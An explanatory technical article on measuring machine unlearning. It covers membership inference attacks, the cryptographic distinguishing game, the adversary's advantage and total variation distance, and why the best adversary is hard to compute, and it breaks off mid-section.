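# Measuring Machine Unlearning by the Advantage of the Best Adversary

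## Background: removing training data from a model and checking that it is gone

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen training examples' influence from a trained machine learning model. A model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, which a training algorithm adjusts until the model performs well on a collection of examples such as labelled photographs or passages of text. An unlearning method changes the finished parameters, aiming for a model that could have resulted from training without the chosen examples. It should use much less computation than training again. Researchers have proposed many such methods since 2015, but Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) point out in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* that there is still no standard measure of whether a method has worked.

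Much of the interest in removing training data from models comes from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, obliges organisations to erase a person's data "without undue delay" on certain grounds. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists withdrawn consent and unlawful processing among these grounds. Regulators can also act without a request. According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, an authority that finds unlawful processing may order a developer to erase the offending part of a dataset. If that is impossible, the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided the measure is proportionate. A developer facing such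 an order has reason to show that a less drastic remedy works.

Another reason to remove training data is security. An attacker may have added poisoned examples, such as mislabeled photographs of stop signs with a small sticker on them, so that the trained model misreads any sign with that sticker. A developer who finds these photographs wants to delete them and also remove their effect on the model.

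### Why deleting the record is not enough

Deleting a file from a dataset does not change a model that has already been trained on it. Shi Zenglin, a computer scientist at Hefei University of Technology, uses a birthday as an example in an interview for *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (王, 2026), a Chinese news article on whether deleting a chat makes a model forget it. If training has linked a person to a date, the link is stored in the model's parameters, and the model may produce the date in a new conversation long after the user deleted the old one. *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (Shrishak, 2025), a study for the EDPB, therefore treats deleting personal data and deleting their influence on the trained model as separate tasks.

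Removing an example's influence from a trained model is hard because training proceeds in small steps, each starting from the parameters the previous step produced. An example used early therefore affects everything after it. Nobody can remove one person's photograph by finding the parameters that hold it and setting them to zero.

Machine unlearning and its evaluation use three sets of data. The *forget set* contains the training examples to remove, the *retain set* contains the training examples that stay, and the *test set* contains examples never used in training. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on 10,000 scans, and the patients behind 100 of them withdraw their consent. Those 100 scans are the forget set, and the other 9,900 are the retain set. Another 100 scans that the classifier never trained on can serve as the test set. They should come from the same hospital, because otherwise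 a difference between the forgotten and unseen scans may only reflect a difference between hospitals.

### Retraining, exact unlearning and approximate unlearning

The cleanest remedy is *retraining*, or training a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. The forget set cannot influence the retrained model, and researchers judge other methods against it. Retraining is expensive, though. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of more than 100 million dollars for training GPT-4, a language model from 2023, and few developers would pay that for each deletion request. Retraining also requires the developer to still have the training data.

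Two training runs on the same data end in different models, because training usually begins from random parameters and takes the examples in random order. Retraining therefore produces a *distribution* of models, meaning a range of possible results with a probability for each. Unlearning also produces a distribution, since it starts from a model that came out of one random run and often adds more randomness. An evaluator has to measure how far apart these two distributions are.

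Comparing the parameters of one unlearned model with those of one retrained model does not show whether the data is gone. Hayes and colleagues note that reordering the internal units of many networks leaves the function they compute unchanged, so two models can have very different parameters and behave identically. Shrishak cites work showing that training sets with no examples in common can also produce models with similar parameters. Shrishak also doubts that indistinguishability from retraining is the right goal, because retraining itself varies from run to run. This objection is much weaker against comparisons of distributions than against comparisons of single models, because distributions already include that variation, though an evaluator may have to train a great many models to compare them.

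*Exact unlearning* requires the two distributions to be the same. Write $R$ for the retain set, $F$ for the forget set, $A$ for the training algorithm and $M = A(R \cup F)$ for the original model. The definition in *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) then amounts to

$$U(M, F, R) \overset{d}{=} A(R).$$

Here $U$ is the unlearning method, and $\overset{d}{=}$ means that both sides have the same distribution. Retraining satisfies the equation trivially. A scheme called SISA satisfies it with less computation by splitting the training data into separate shards, training a model on each and combining their predictions. With 20 equal shards, one deletion requires retraining only one model, on a twentieth of the data. But a hundred scattered deletions may well affect all 20 shards, and then every model must be retrained. Each shard must also be large enough to train a decent model.

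*Approximate unlearning* accepts some difference between the distributions in return for speed. One common method is to continue training on the retain set, in the hope that the influence of the forget set fades. Another is to run training in reverse on the forget set, adjusting the parameters to increase the model's errors there. Such methods usually come with no guarantee, but a few offer certified removal, which is a proved bound on the distance to a retrained model. Most of the theory, however, concerns models with convex training objectives, which are mathematically far simpler than deep neural networks. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, describes the accuracy and certifiability of most unlearning methods as poorly understood. Evaluators therefore generally have to rely on experiment for deep networks.

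### Testing with membership inference

Questioning a model about the removed data can fail to reveal information it still holds. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study in which standard tests suggested successful forgetting, but reworded questions and strategic prompts could still draw out the information. Damage to the model can also be mistaken for forgetting. When Shi's team applied an existing unlearning method to a model and asked which city a person lived in, the model repeated one word over and over. It gave the same word when asked about the colour of someone's hair in a photograph. This model would have scored very well on a test that counted only leaked facts.

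*Membership inference* is the narrower task of determining whether a particular example was in the training data. It can work because models tend to fit their training examples more closely than other examples, for instance by giving the correct label a higher probability. The simplest attack guesses "member" when that probability is above a threshold. A more elaborate attack uses *shadow models*, which the evaluator trains on data they choose. Because the evaluator knows which examples went into each shadow model, they can train a second classifier to recognize how outputs differ between used and unused examples, then apply it to the model under test. Hayes and colleagues ran two attacks on image classifiers that had not unlearned anything, and both guessed right more than 78% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. After unlearning, the attack has to distinguish examples the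 model unlearned from examples it never saw. Attacks vary a good deal in strength, and those that fit a separate rule to each example are generally stronger than those that use one rule for all examples.

### The distinguishing game and the adversary's advantage

Cryptographers use a standard game to measure how well anyone can tell two things apart. A challenger flips a fair coin and keeps the result, called the hidden bit, secret. The bit selects one of two situations. An observer, the *adversary*, sees what the selected situation produces and guesses the bit. The adversary can be any procedure, from a fixed threshold to a large neural network, though definitions often require it to run in reasonable time. In a test of a cipher, the two situations might be encryptions of two different messages, and the cipher is good if no adversary guesses noticeably better than chance.

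Tu and colleagues apply the game to unlearning. A hidden bit determines whether the adversary receives examples from the forget set or the test set, and the adversary can query the unlearned model before guessing. In other researchers' version, the adversary tries to distinguish an unlearned model from a retrained one. Both versions measure success in the same way.

The *advantage* of an adversary is the difference between its rates of giving the same answer in the two situations:

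$$\text{Adv} = \left|\Pr(\text{answer "forgotten"} \mid \text{forget set}) - \Pr(\text{answer "forgotten"} \mid \text{test set})\right|.$$

Suppose an attack is given 100 examples from the forget set and 100 from the test set, and it answers "forgotten" for 80 of the first group and 40 of the second. It is right about 80 forgotten examples and 60 unseen ones, so its accuracy is 140 out of 200, or 70%. Its advantage is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. In a balanced test, which has equally many examples from each set, the advantage is twice the accuracy minus one, up to sign, which here gives 2 × 0.70 − 1 = 0.40. By the same conversion, the 78% accuracy that Hayes and colleagues measured before any unlearning is an advantage of 0.56.

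The phrase "up to sign" matters for attacks that are usually wrong. An attack with 30% accuracy also has an advantage of 0.40, since anyone could reverse its outputs and be right 70% of the time. Accuracy can also mislead when the two groups differ in size. With 900 unseen examples and 100 forgotten ones, a procedure that always outputs "never seen" is 90% accurate, but its advantage is zero because its output is the same for both groups.

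### Total variation distance

How large can the advantage get? Suppose the adversary learns only whether the model is confident or hesitant about a single example, with these probabilities:

| Situation | Confident | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|
| Example from the forget set | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Example from the test set | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The *total variation distance* between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event:

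$$\text{TV}(P, Q) = \max_E |P(E) - Q(E)|.$$

With two outcomes, there are four events to check. "Confident" has probability 0.8 in one row and 0.4 in the other, and "hesitant" has 0.2 and 0.6, so both differ by 0.4. "Either" has probability 1 in both rows and "neither" has probability 0 in both, so their differences are 0. The distance is the largest difference, 0.4.

This number is also the best possible advantage from one observation. An adversary that does not use chance can only choose the outcomes after which it will answer "forgotten". Its choice is an event $E$, its advantage is $|P(E) - Q(E)|$, and the best choice is by definition the one that attains the total variation distance. Random guessing does not help. If the adversary answers "forgotten" with probability $r$ after a confident output and $s$ after a hesitant one, its advantage is

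$$|(0.8r + 0.2s) - (0.4r + 0.6s)| = 0.4\,|r - s|,$$

which never exceeds 0.4. It reaches 0.4 when the adversary always answers "forgotten" after a confident output and never after a hesitant one. In other words, the best rule picks whichever situation makes the observation more probable. The strongest attacks on real models try to approximate this comparison of likelihoods.

The limit applies only to a single observation. If an adversary sees two independent observations and answers "forgotten" only when both are confident, it gives that answer with probability 0.64 in the first situation and 0.16 in the second, so its advantage is 0.48.

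An outcome can also be an entire model. An event is then a set of models, and the distance compares unlearning with retraining directly. Exact unlearning means a distance of zero, so no adversary can do better than guessing. The converse is harder to use, because testing an attack gives only a lower bound on the best advantage. If one attack has an advantage of 0.10, a better attack might still reach 0.50.

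### Why raw attack accuracy misleads

Many evaluators run a membership inference attack on the unlearned model and treat attack accuracy near 50% as success. Shrishak objects that a well-built model may resist such attacks even before unlearning, in which case a result near 50% is no evidence that unlearning did anything.

Measurements by Tu and colleagues support this. They scored image classifiers by one minus the attack's AUC, where the AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a random forgotten example as more likely forgotten than a random unseen one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and evaluators read a higher score as better unlearning. Among classifiers trained with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the contribution of any single example, models that had unlearned nothing already scored 0.451. Retrained models scored 0.479, and models treated with SalUn, an approximate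 method that alters the parameters most relevant to the forget set, scored 0.488. SalUn thus scored higher than retraining, the standard it tries to imitate, though the gap is small enough to be chance, with standard errors of up to 0.005 on each figure. Among classifiers trained without differential privacy, retraining scored highest, at 0.488, but untouched models scored 0.380, higher than all six approximate methods, which scored between 0.244 and 0.325.

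Raw accuracy has no fixed value that a retrained model is sure to receive. Tu and colleagues illustrate this with six examples, A to F, none of which the retrained model has seen. Their imaginary attack labels A, E and F "forgotten" and B, C and D "never seen". If the forget set is A, B and C, the attack is right about two of the six, or 33%. If the forget set is D, E and F, it is right about four, or 67%. The retrained model is the same in both cases and contains no trace of any of the examples, so the difference comes entirely from the attack's answers and how the examples were split.

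## Setting up the game and defining unlearning quality

The imaginary attack's two accuracies of 33% and 67% on examples A to F average to 50%, which is a sensible result for a retrained model. Tu, Hu and Ma (2025) use this averaging to define unlearning quality in *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, the final version of their 2024 paper. In their test, the *unlearning sample inference game*, they score an unlearning method by the best adversary's advantage, averaged over every possible split of the data.

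### How one round of the game works

The evaluator starts with a dataset $D$, an *unlearning portion* $\alpha$ and a *sensitivity distribution*. The unlearning portion is the share of the training data the model must forget. The sensitivity distribution gives each example in $D$ a weight, and the adversary sees higher-weighted examples more often.

1. The evaluator splits $D$ at random into a retain set $R$, a forget set $F$ and a test set $T$. The forget and test sets have the same size, and $\alpha = |F|/|R \cup F|$. All splits that satisfy these two conditions are equally likely.
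2. The *challenger*, who plays the part of the developer, trains a model on $R \cup F$ and applies the unlearning method $U$ to remove $F$. The result is the unlearned model $m$. The challenger never uses $T$.
3. The evaluator picks a hidden bit $b$ and sets up an *oracle*, a device that hands out examples on request. If $b = 0$ the oracle draws from the forget set, and if $b = 1$ it draws from the test set.
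4. The adversary gets access to $m$ and to the oracle. Each call to the oracle returns one example, with probability proportional to its weight. The bit stays the same for the whole round, so all the examples come from the same set.
5. The adversary guesses $b$.

For the hospital with 10,000 training scans and 100 unseen ones, $D$ contains 10,100 scans and $\alpha$ is 0.01. A dataset of $n$ examples gives forget and test sets of $\alpha n/(1+\alpha)$ examples each. Suppose one forgotten scan has weight 10, perhaps because it reveals a stigmatised disease, and the other 99 have weight 1. When the oracle draws from the forget set, it then returns that scan with probability 10/109, or about 9%, compared with 1% under equal weights. Tu and colleagues gave all examples equal weight in their experiments.

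The adversary does not know the split or the bit, but it may know nearly everything else. The definition of unlearning quality allows any efficient algorithm as the adversary, including one with $D$, the training algorithm and the unlearning method written into its code. Hayes and colleagues, who defined an earlier game with a single example per round, make the same assumption explicit by giving their adversary access to the data distribution and both algorithms.

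### The advantage and Q

Write $S_\alpha$ for the collection of all allowed splits and $G$ for the adversary, since $A$ already stands for the training algorithm. Let $G = 1$ mean that the adversary answers "forgotten". Its advantage against the unlearning method $U$ is

$$\text{Adv}(G, U) = \frac{1}{|S_\alpha|}\left|\sum_{s \in S_\alpha}\Big[\Pr(G = 1 \mid s, b = 0) - \Pr(G = 1 \mid s, b = 1)\Big]\right|.$$

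The probabilities are over all the randomness in training, unlearning, the oracle and the adversary. The bracketed term is the simpler advantage without its absolute value, so it is negative on a split where the adversary outputs "forgotten" more often for unseen examples than for forgotten ones.

*Unlearning quality* is one minus the supremum of the advantage:

$$Q(U) = 1 - \sup_{G}\,\text{Adv}(G, U).$$

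The supremum is the smallest number that no allowed adversary's advantage exceeds. If the best adversary answers "forgotten" in 70% of rounds with the forget set and 45% of rounds with the test set, its advantage is 0.25 and $Q$ is 0.75. A method scores 1 if no allowed adversary can do better than guessing, and 0 if some allowed adversary is always right or comes arbitrarily close.

Only efficient adversaries count. For an adversary that can only query the model, efficient means that its running time is at most polynomial in the size of the dataset, as is usual in cryptography. This restriction matters when, for example, an unlearning method encrypts a list of the forgotten examples, discards the key, and hides the encrypted list among the model's parameters. An adversary with unlimited time could break the encryption and win every round, but an efficient one would learn nothing from the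 list.

### Why no adversary can beat retraining

Tu and colleagues prove that every adversary, even one with unlimited computing power, has zero advantage against retraining, so $Q(\text{retraining}) = 1$. The proof pairs each split with another in which the forget and test sets are swapped.

Let $g(R, X)$ be the probability that the adversary answers "forgotten" when the model comes from training on $R$ alone and the oracle draws from the set $X$. Retraining ignores the forget set, so the distribution of the model depends only on $R$. The split $(R, F, T)$ therefore contributes

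$$g(R, F) - g(R, T)$$

to the sum in the advantage. Its twin $(R, T, F)$ has the same retain set and hence the same distribution of models, but the oracle's two sources have changed places. The twin contributes

$$g(R, T) - g(R, F),$$

and the two contributions add up to zero. Because $F$ and $T$ have equal size, the twin is always an allowed split. Because they have no examples in common, no split is its own twin. The whole collection $S_\alpha$ therefore falls into pairs that cancel, and the advantage is zero.

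The attack on A to F shows the cancellation. It labels A, E and F "forgotten" whatever the split. When the forget set is A, B and C, it gives that label to one of the three forgotten examples and two of the three unseen ones, which contributes 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. The twin split contributes +1/3. The attack may well be biased, for example by labelling every easy photograph "forgotten", but the bias helps it on one split exactly as much as it hurts it on the twin.

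This works only because the absolute value is taken after the sum. If it were taken for each split before averaging, both splits would contribute 1/3, and retraining would appear to leak information about data it never used. The cancellation needs only one split and its twin, which is the idea behind the SWAP test.

### What the design choices cost

The proof requires the forget and test sets to be the same size. If the forget set had 100 examples and the test set 200, an adversary could call the oracle until it had seen more than 100 different examples, or had gone a very long time without a new one, and then guess the bit without looking at the model. Uniform splitting prevents a similar shortcut. If the forget set always consisted of photographs of cats and the test set included other animals, the adversary could guess the bit from the photographs alone. For this reason, Naderloui, Yan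 and colleagues (2025) exclude the removal of an entire class from their experiments in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*.

Real deletion requests, however, are not a uniform sample. The people who ask for removal may have unusual data, and models tend to memorise unusual examples. Naderloui and colleagues tested the effect of this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, using Scrub, an unlearning method that pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones while preserving its predictions on the retain set. When they forgot random photographs, their attack distinguished forgotten from unseen ones with 51.75% accuracy. When they forgot a mixture of photographs that the original model had and had not memorised, and attacked only the memorised ones, accuracy rose to 68.27%. In a balanced test, these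 figures correspond to advantages of about 0.04 and 0.37. Both come from a single training and unlearning run, but the average for the memorised photographs over ten runs was 65.5%. Accuracy also rose for two other methods, which increase the model's error on the forget set, from 54.75% to 68.5% and from 52.75% to 72.36%. A high $Q$ on random splits can therefore hide serious exposure of the people whose data the model had memorised best.

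Letting the adversary choose the forget set would measure the worst case. Hayes and colleagues considered this variant but decided against it because they wanted to study datasets that people would use to train a useful model. As a compromise, an evaluator can use the sensitivity distribution to put all the weight on memorised examples, so that the oracle shows only those, whether from the forget set or the test set. The splits remain uniform and the weights do not depend on them, so the proof for retraining still holds. However, the composition of the forget set remains random, and this approach does not cover a case where many memorised examples must be removed at once.

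#### Access to the model

By default the adversary has *black-box* access, so it can submit inputs to the model and read the outputs. With *white-box* access it can also read the parameters. This can never lower the best possible advantage, since anyone who has the parameters can compute the outputs. *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2022) states the general rule that applying the same function to samples from two distributions cannot increase the total variation distance between them.

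If an unlearning method left a readable list of the forgotten examples in parameters that have no effect on the outputs, its black-box $Q$ could be 1 while its white-box $Q$ would be 0, the largest possible gap. In practice, access to the parameters does not always help an attacker. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which it did not necessarily make an attack stronger. A developer who offers a model only through a website can reasonably report a black-box score, but one who publishes the parameters needs the white-box score, even though the available white-box attacks may not give a close estimate of it.

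#### One query or many

A *one-query adversary* may call the oracle only once. Tu and colleagues refer to it as the weak adversary. They define the game for any number of calls but restrict their experiments to one, because they knew of no attacks that used more.

Restricting the adversary to one query can raise $Q$ from 0 to 0.99. Suppose an unlearning method perfectly removes 99 of the 100 scans but leaves one that anybody can recognise as training data. A one-query adversary meets that scan in one round out of 100, so its advantage is 0.01 and $Q$ is 0.99. An adversary with unlimited calls sees the whole set. It finds the recognisable scan whenever the oracle draws from the forget set and never when the oracle draws from the test set, so it is always right and $Q$ is 0.

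An adversary can also gain advantage by combining weak evidence from several examples. In the earlier example, the model was confident about forgotten examples with probability 0.8 and about unseen ones with probability 0.4, so one observation gave an advantage of 0.40. If the adversary observes ten different examples, and the model's confidence varies independently between them, the best rule is to answer "forgotten" when the model is confident about at least seven. That happens with probability 0.879 for forgotten examples and 0.055 for unseen ones, which gives an advantage of 0.82. The model's $Q$ is therefore 0.60 against an adversary with one query and at most 0.18 against an adversary with ten.

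An adversary could realistically have a whole group of examples. Tu and colleagues give the case of images from one web page, which a developer probably collected either all together or not at all. Someone who wants to know whether the page was in the training data can pool the evidence from all its images.

Attacks that classify examples jointly now exist for ordinary membership inference. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* that once the adversary has seen the model's outputs, the membership of one example becomes evidence about another. If a model is confident about two nearly identical photographs, either could explain the confidence, so learning that one was in the training data makes the other less likely to have been. Their cascading attack first classifies the examples with the clearest evidence, then trains new shadow models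 that take those answers into account, and repeats. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it identified more than five times as many members as a leading attack that classifies examples separately, when both were limited to misclassifying 0.001% of non-members as members. An evaluator would have to adapt it to the unlearning game, where all the examples in a round share the same answer, but a lack of known joint attacks no longer justifies relying on one-query scores.

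#### The training algorithm

The challenger also chooses how to train the original model. Tu and colleagues allow this because certified removal methods usually need a training algorithm designed for them. As a result, $Q$ measures training and unlearning together, and a high score may come more from the training. When Tu and colleagues trained image classifiers with differential privacy at the strictest setting in that experiment, a model that had unlearned nothing had an estimated $Q$ of 0.972, compared with 0.587 without differential privacy. The stricter training also reduced the classifier's accuracy from 66.0% to 48.5%.

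### The best adversary and total variation distance

Tu and colleagues define $Q$ with a supremum but do not work out its value. Their definitions imply an exact expression for it when the adversary has unlimited computation and oracle calls.

Such an adversary can learn the entire set that the oracle draws from if every example has nonzero weight. It knows the set's size, so it keeps calling the oracle until it has seen that many different examples. For a set of 100 equally weighted examples, this takes about 519 calls on average. The adversary then has to decide whether this set, $X$, is the forget set or the test set.

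The splits are uniform and the forget and test sets have equal size, so any given $X$ is equally likely to be either one, and all evidence about which it is must come from the model. Let $P_X$ be the distribution of the unlearned model when $X$ was the forget set, and $N_X$ its distribution when $X$ was the test set and the challenger removed some other set of the same size. Both distributions average over all ways of dividing the remaining examples.

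For each $X$, the adversary chooses an event $E_X$, a set of models after which it will answer "forgotten". Its advantage is the average of $P_X(E_X) - N_X(E_X)$ over all $X$, up to sign. It can choose a different event for every $X$, and the largest difference it can achieve for a given $X$ is by definition the total variation distance. Therefore

$$\sup_{G}\,\text{Adv}(G, U) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\text{TV}(P_X, N_X)\big],$$

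where $\mathbb{E}_X$ is the average over all sets $X$ of the right size. No adversary can exceed this value, because the examples it gets from the oracle contain no information beyond $X$ itself. Since $Q$ counts only efficient adversaries, $Q$ is at least one minus this average. The formula also gives a second proof of the theorem about retraining. Given $X$, the retain set has the same distribution whether $X$ is the forget set or the test set, so $P_X$ and $N_X$ are equal and every distance is zero.

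As with a single observation, the best rule picks whichever situation makes the model more probable. The optimal adversary therefore computes the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda_X(m) = \frac{P_X(m)}{N_X(m)}$$

and answers "forgotten" when it is above 1. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, adds that tests of this form are also the best at any other threshold: no test that raises equally few false alarms detects more true cases. (For continuous parameters the ratio compares probability densities.)

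A small example makes the formula concrete. Let $D$ consist of three photographs $a$, $b$ and $c$, with one in each set. Suppose an unlearning method works perfectly 70% of the time, returning a model trained only on the retained photograph, and does nothing the other 30% of the time. Suppose also that training involves no chance, and that the adversary can recognise from a model which photographs it was trained on. When the oracle returns $a$, the possibilities are these:

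| Photographs behind the model | Probability if $a$ was forgotten | Probability if $a$ was never seen |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 0.15 | 0 |
| $a$ and $c$ | 0.15 | 0 |
| $b$ and $c$ | 0 | 0.30 |
| $b$ only | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| $c$ only | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The adversary answers "forgotten" for the models in the top two rows and "never seen" for the model in the third. For the last two rows the ratio is 1, so both answers are equally good. The total variation distance is 0.30, and it is the same for $b$ and $c$, so $Q$ is 0.70. $Q$ does not distinguish failing completely in some runs from failing partially in all of them, so a method that left a fainter trace in every run could have the same score.

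Related results exist for ordinary membership inference. Mahloujifar and colleagues let the adversary choose a dataset and one extra example, and the challenger trains with or without that example. They show that the best advantage equals the total variation distance between the two distributions of models. The closest published result to the unlearning formula is in *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida, 2023). The paper defines the security of a training procedure through its best attack and shows that, in the balanced case, this security is one minus a total variation distance averaged over examples.

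Aubinais and colleagues also explain why such definitions need to average over datasets. If the training set is fixed, one of the possible attacks has the list of members written into its code. That attack is right every time against any model, so the supremum is always 1 and can't distinguish one model from another. The same would happen in the unlearning game if the evaluator took the supremum on a single split.

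With one call to the oracle and equal weights, the formula is the same except that a single example $x$ replaces the set $X$. Naderloui and colleagues estimate the likelihood ratio for this case. For each example, they train one group of shadow models with it and then unlearn it, train another group without it and unlearn something else, and compare the two groups' confidence on that example.

### A perfect score for a useless model

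Suppose an unlearning method replaces the trained model with one that has random parameters. The new model does not depend on the split, so $P_X$ and $N_X$ are the same for every $X$. No adversary has any advantage, and $Q$ is exactly 1. But the method has removed everything the model had learned, not just the forgotten data. On a task with ten equally common classes, the new model would be right about 10% of the time.

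Unlearning methods can come close to this in practice. *Representation Unlearning*, a 2026 paper about a method with adjustable forgetting strength, reports a "utility collapse" on CIFAR-10. At moderate settings, the classifier stayed 100% accurate on its training data. At the strongest setting, accuracy was about 12% to 14%, little better than guessing.

Evaluators therefore have to measure utility, the model's usefulness for its original task, separately from $Q$. Triantafillou and colleagues, who organised the first unlearning competition at NeurIPS in 2023, combined the two in one score:

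$$\text{score} = \text{forgetting quality} \times \frac{\text{retain accuracy, unlearned}}{\text{retain accuracy, retrained}} \times \frac{\text{test accuracy, unlearned}}{\text{test accuracy, retrained}}.$$

Their measure of forgetting quality differs from $Q$, but $Q could replace it. The retrained CIFAR-10 classifier of Naderloui and colleagues had 99.79% accuracy on the retain set and 90.71% on the test set. Relative to that classifier, a random model with $Q = 1$ and 10% accuracy would score about 0.011. A product is convenient for ranking competitors, but it lets good accuracy make up for poor forgetting. A $Q$ of 0.8 with 90% of the original usefulness scores 0.72, the same as a $Q$ of 0.9 with 80%. Someone who has to answer a deletion request should see $Q$ and usefulness separately.

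The random model also shows that $Q = 1$ does not imply that a model resembles a retrained one, even though exact unlearning implies $Q = 1$. This is because $N_X$ describes models that went through the unlearning method with some other forget set, so any damage that the method does to every model appears in both distributions and cancels.

Naderloui and colleagues measure the distance to retraining with a second game, in which the adversary sees an output from either the unlearned model or a model that never trained on the example. They tried both games on a method that deletes the smallest parameters and then continues training on the retain set. Over ten runs, their attack distinguished forgotten from unseen examples with 54.4% accuracy (an advantage of 0.09) and unlearned from retrained models with 81.1% accuracy (an advantage of 0.62). The method protected the forgotten examples fairly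 well against that attack, but the models it produced behaved quite differently from retrained ones.

The oracle never draws from the retain set, so $Q$ does not measure what happens to the data that stay. A newer game in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) has three possible answers instead of two, so the adversary must also identify the retained examples. Damage to accuracy on the retain set needs a separate check, and average accuracy can miss some of it. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Naderloui and colleagues, Scrub kept 97.58% accuracy on the retain set as a whole, about two points below retraining. On the retained photographs that the original model had memorised, its accuracy was 70.10%, compared with 96.19% for the retrained model.

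## Why the best adversary cannot be computed

The best advantage in the three-photograph game was easy to calculate because the table listed every model that unlearning could produce and its probability. For a real network, the evaluator would have to average over every split, find the probability of every possible set of parameters, and add up the differences. The evaluator can't do any of this exactly, but an approximate answer is usually acceptable, so some of these obstacles matter much less than others.

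### The number of splits

Tu and colleagues consider the exact advantage infeasible to compute because it averages over all splits. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a dataset of only 22 examples has 18 in the retain set, 2 in the forget set and 2 in the test set. The number of ways to divide them is

$$\frac{22!}{18!\,2!\,2!} = 43{,}890.$$

Training is random, so the evaluator would also have to train and unlearn many times for each split. The hospital's 10,100 scans can be split in about $10^{484}$ ways.

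However, the evaluator can estimate an average without computing every term. They can fix one adversary, play rounds with random splits and random hidden bits, and count the correct guesses. About 1,540 rounds are enough to estimate the adversary's advantage to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. This holds whether there are 43,890 splits or $10^{484}$, much as a poll of 1,500 voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. Training 1,540 models takes a lot of computation but is possible for small networks.

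The evaluator must choose the adversary before drawing the splits. Otherwise, an adversary with the answers written into its code could always be right, as Tu and colleagues prove for two overlapping splits. The evaluator can therefore use random splits to estimate one adversary's advantage well, but not to search all possible adversaries for the best one.

### Estimating the distance from samples

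The evaluator could also try to estimate the total variation distance directly, without an adversary. To draw a model from $P_X$, they train on a random split that has $X$ as its forget set and then unlearn $X$. To draw from $N_X$, they put $X$ in the test set instead. Each draw requires a training run and gives the evaluator one model, but not the probability of that model.

*Estimating the Unseen* (Valiant and Valiant, 2015) illustrates the difficulty with two samples of 1,000 draws from the same uniform distribution over 10,000 outcomes. Each sample contains at most 10% of the outcomes, and only about 1% are likely to appear in both. Comparing the observed frequencies directly would give a distance of about 0.91, although the true distance is zero.

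Better estimators exist, but they do not help much. *The Power of Linear Estimators* (Valiant and Valiant, 2011) gives one that estimates the distance between two unknown distributions over $n$ outcomes to within $\epsilon$ from about $n/(\epsilon^2 \log n)$ samples of each. For any fixed $\epsilon$, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. A toy model with ten 32-bit parameters has $2^{320}$, or about $10^{96}$, possible settings, so the evaluator would need about $10^{94}$ training runs, ignoring constants. The easier task of telling whether two distributions are identical or clearly different takes roughly $n^{2/3}$ samples, which is still about $10^{64}$ runs.

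These are worst-case figures for an evaluator who knows nothing about the distributions, but some kinds of distribution are much easier to compare. *Efficient Distance Approximation for Structured High-Dimensional Distributions via Learning*, by Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues, studies Bayesian networks, in which each variable depends directly on certain others. If the evaluator knows which variables depend on which, and each depends directly on only a few, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the number of variables. Trained neural networks might have equally helpful structure, so the lower bound does not prove their distance impossible to estimate. But an evaluator would have to identify that structure and justify relying on it.

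The evaluator can also simplify what they observe by recording only whether each model's confidence on one scan is high or low. There are then two possible outcomes instead of $10^{96}$, and a few hundred models from each distribution are enough for a rough estimate. But this discards information, so the two distributions of outcomes can be much closer together than the two distributions of models.

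### Computing the distance from the code

An evaluator usually has the training and unlearning code, which contains far more information than a sample of finished models. Could a program use that code to compute the distance?

Sahai and Vadhan (2003), in *A complete problem for statistical zero knowledge*, study a general version of this question called Statistical Difference. The input is two circuits, fixed computations that turn random bits into outputs. As Berman, Degwekar and colleagues (2019) explain in *Statistical Difference Beyond the Polarizing Regime*, the task is to decide whether the two output distributions are at least 2/3 apart or at most 1/3 apart, given that one of these is true. Sahai and Vadhan prove that the problem is *complete* for statistical zero knowledge, a class of problems in which a prover can convince a verifier that the answer is yes while revealing almost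 nothing else. Completeness means that the problem is in the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it, so an efficient algorithm for Statistical Difference would solve every problem in the class efficiently. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists.

Training followed by unlearning also turns random bits into an output, so comparing $P_X$ with $N_X$ is a case of this general problem. A hard problem can have many easy cases, so this does not prove that the comparison is hard. To prove that, one has to show how to turn any two circuits into an unlearning method.

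An unlearning method can encode an instance of Statistical Difference if it may be any program. Suppose two circuits $C_0$ and $C_1$ have output distributions a distance $d$ apart, and the dataset contains three photographs. The method discards the trained model and writes three strings into its parameters, one for each photograph. It draws the forgotten photograph's string from $C_0$ and the other two from $C_1$. When the oracle returns photograph $a$, the string for $a$ alone gives the adversary an advantage of $d$. Only two strings have different distributions in the two situations, so the best advantage is at most $2d$. Berman and colleagues describe a procedure from Sahai and Vadhan that pushes large distances close to 1 and small ones close to 0, so the factor of two does not matter. Anyone who could efficiently approximate the best unbounded advantage for every unlearning method could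 therefore solve Statistical Difference. But nobody would use such a method, and the argument does not show that the best advantage is hard to compute for fine-tuning or any other specific method.

#### The missing probabilities

The calculation would be much easier if the evaluator could compute the probability of any given model. The total variation distance can be written as an average over models drawn from $P_X$:

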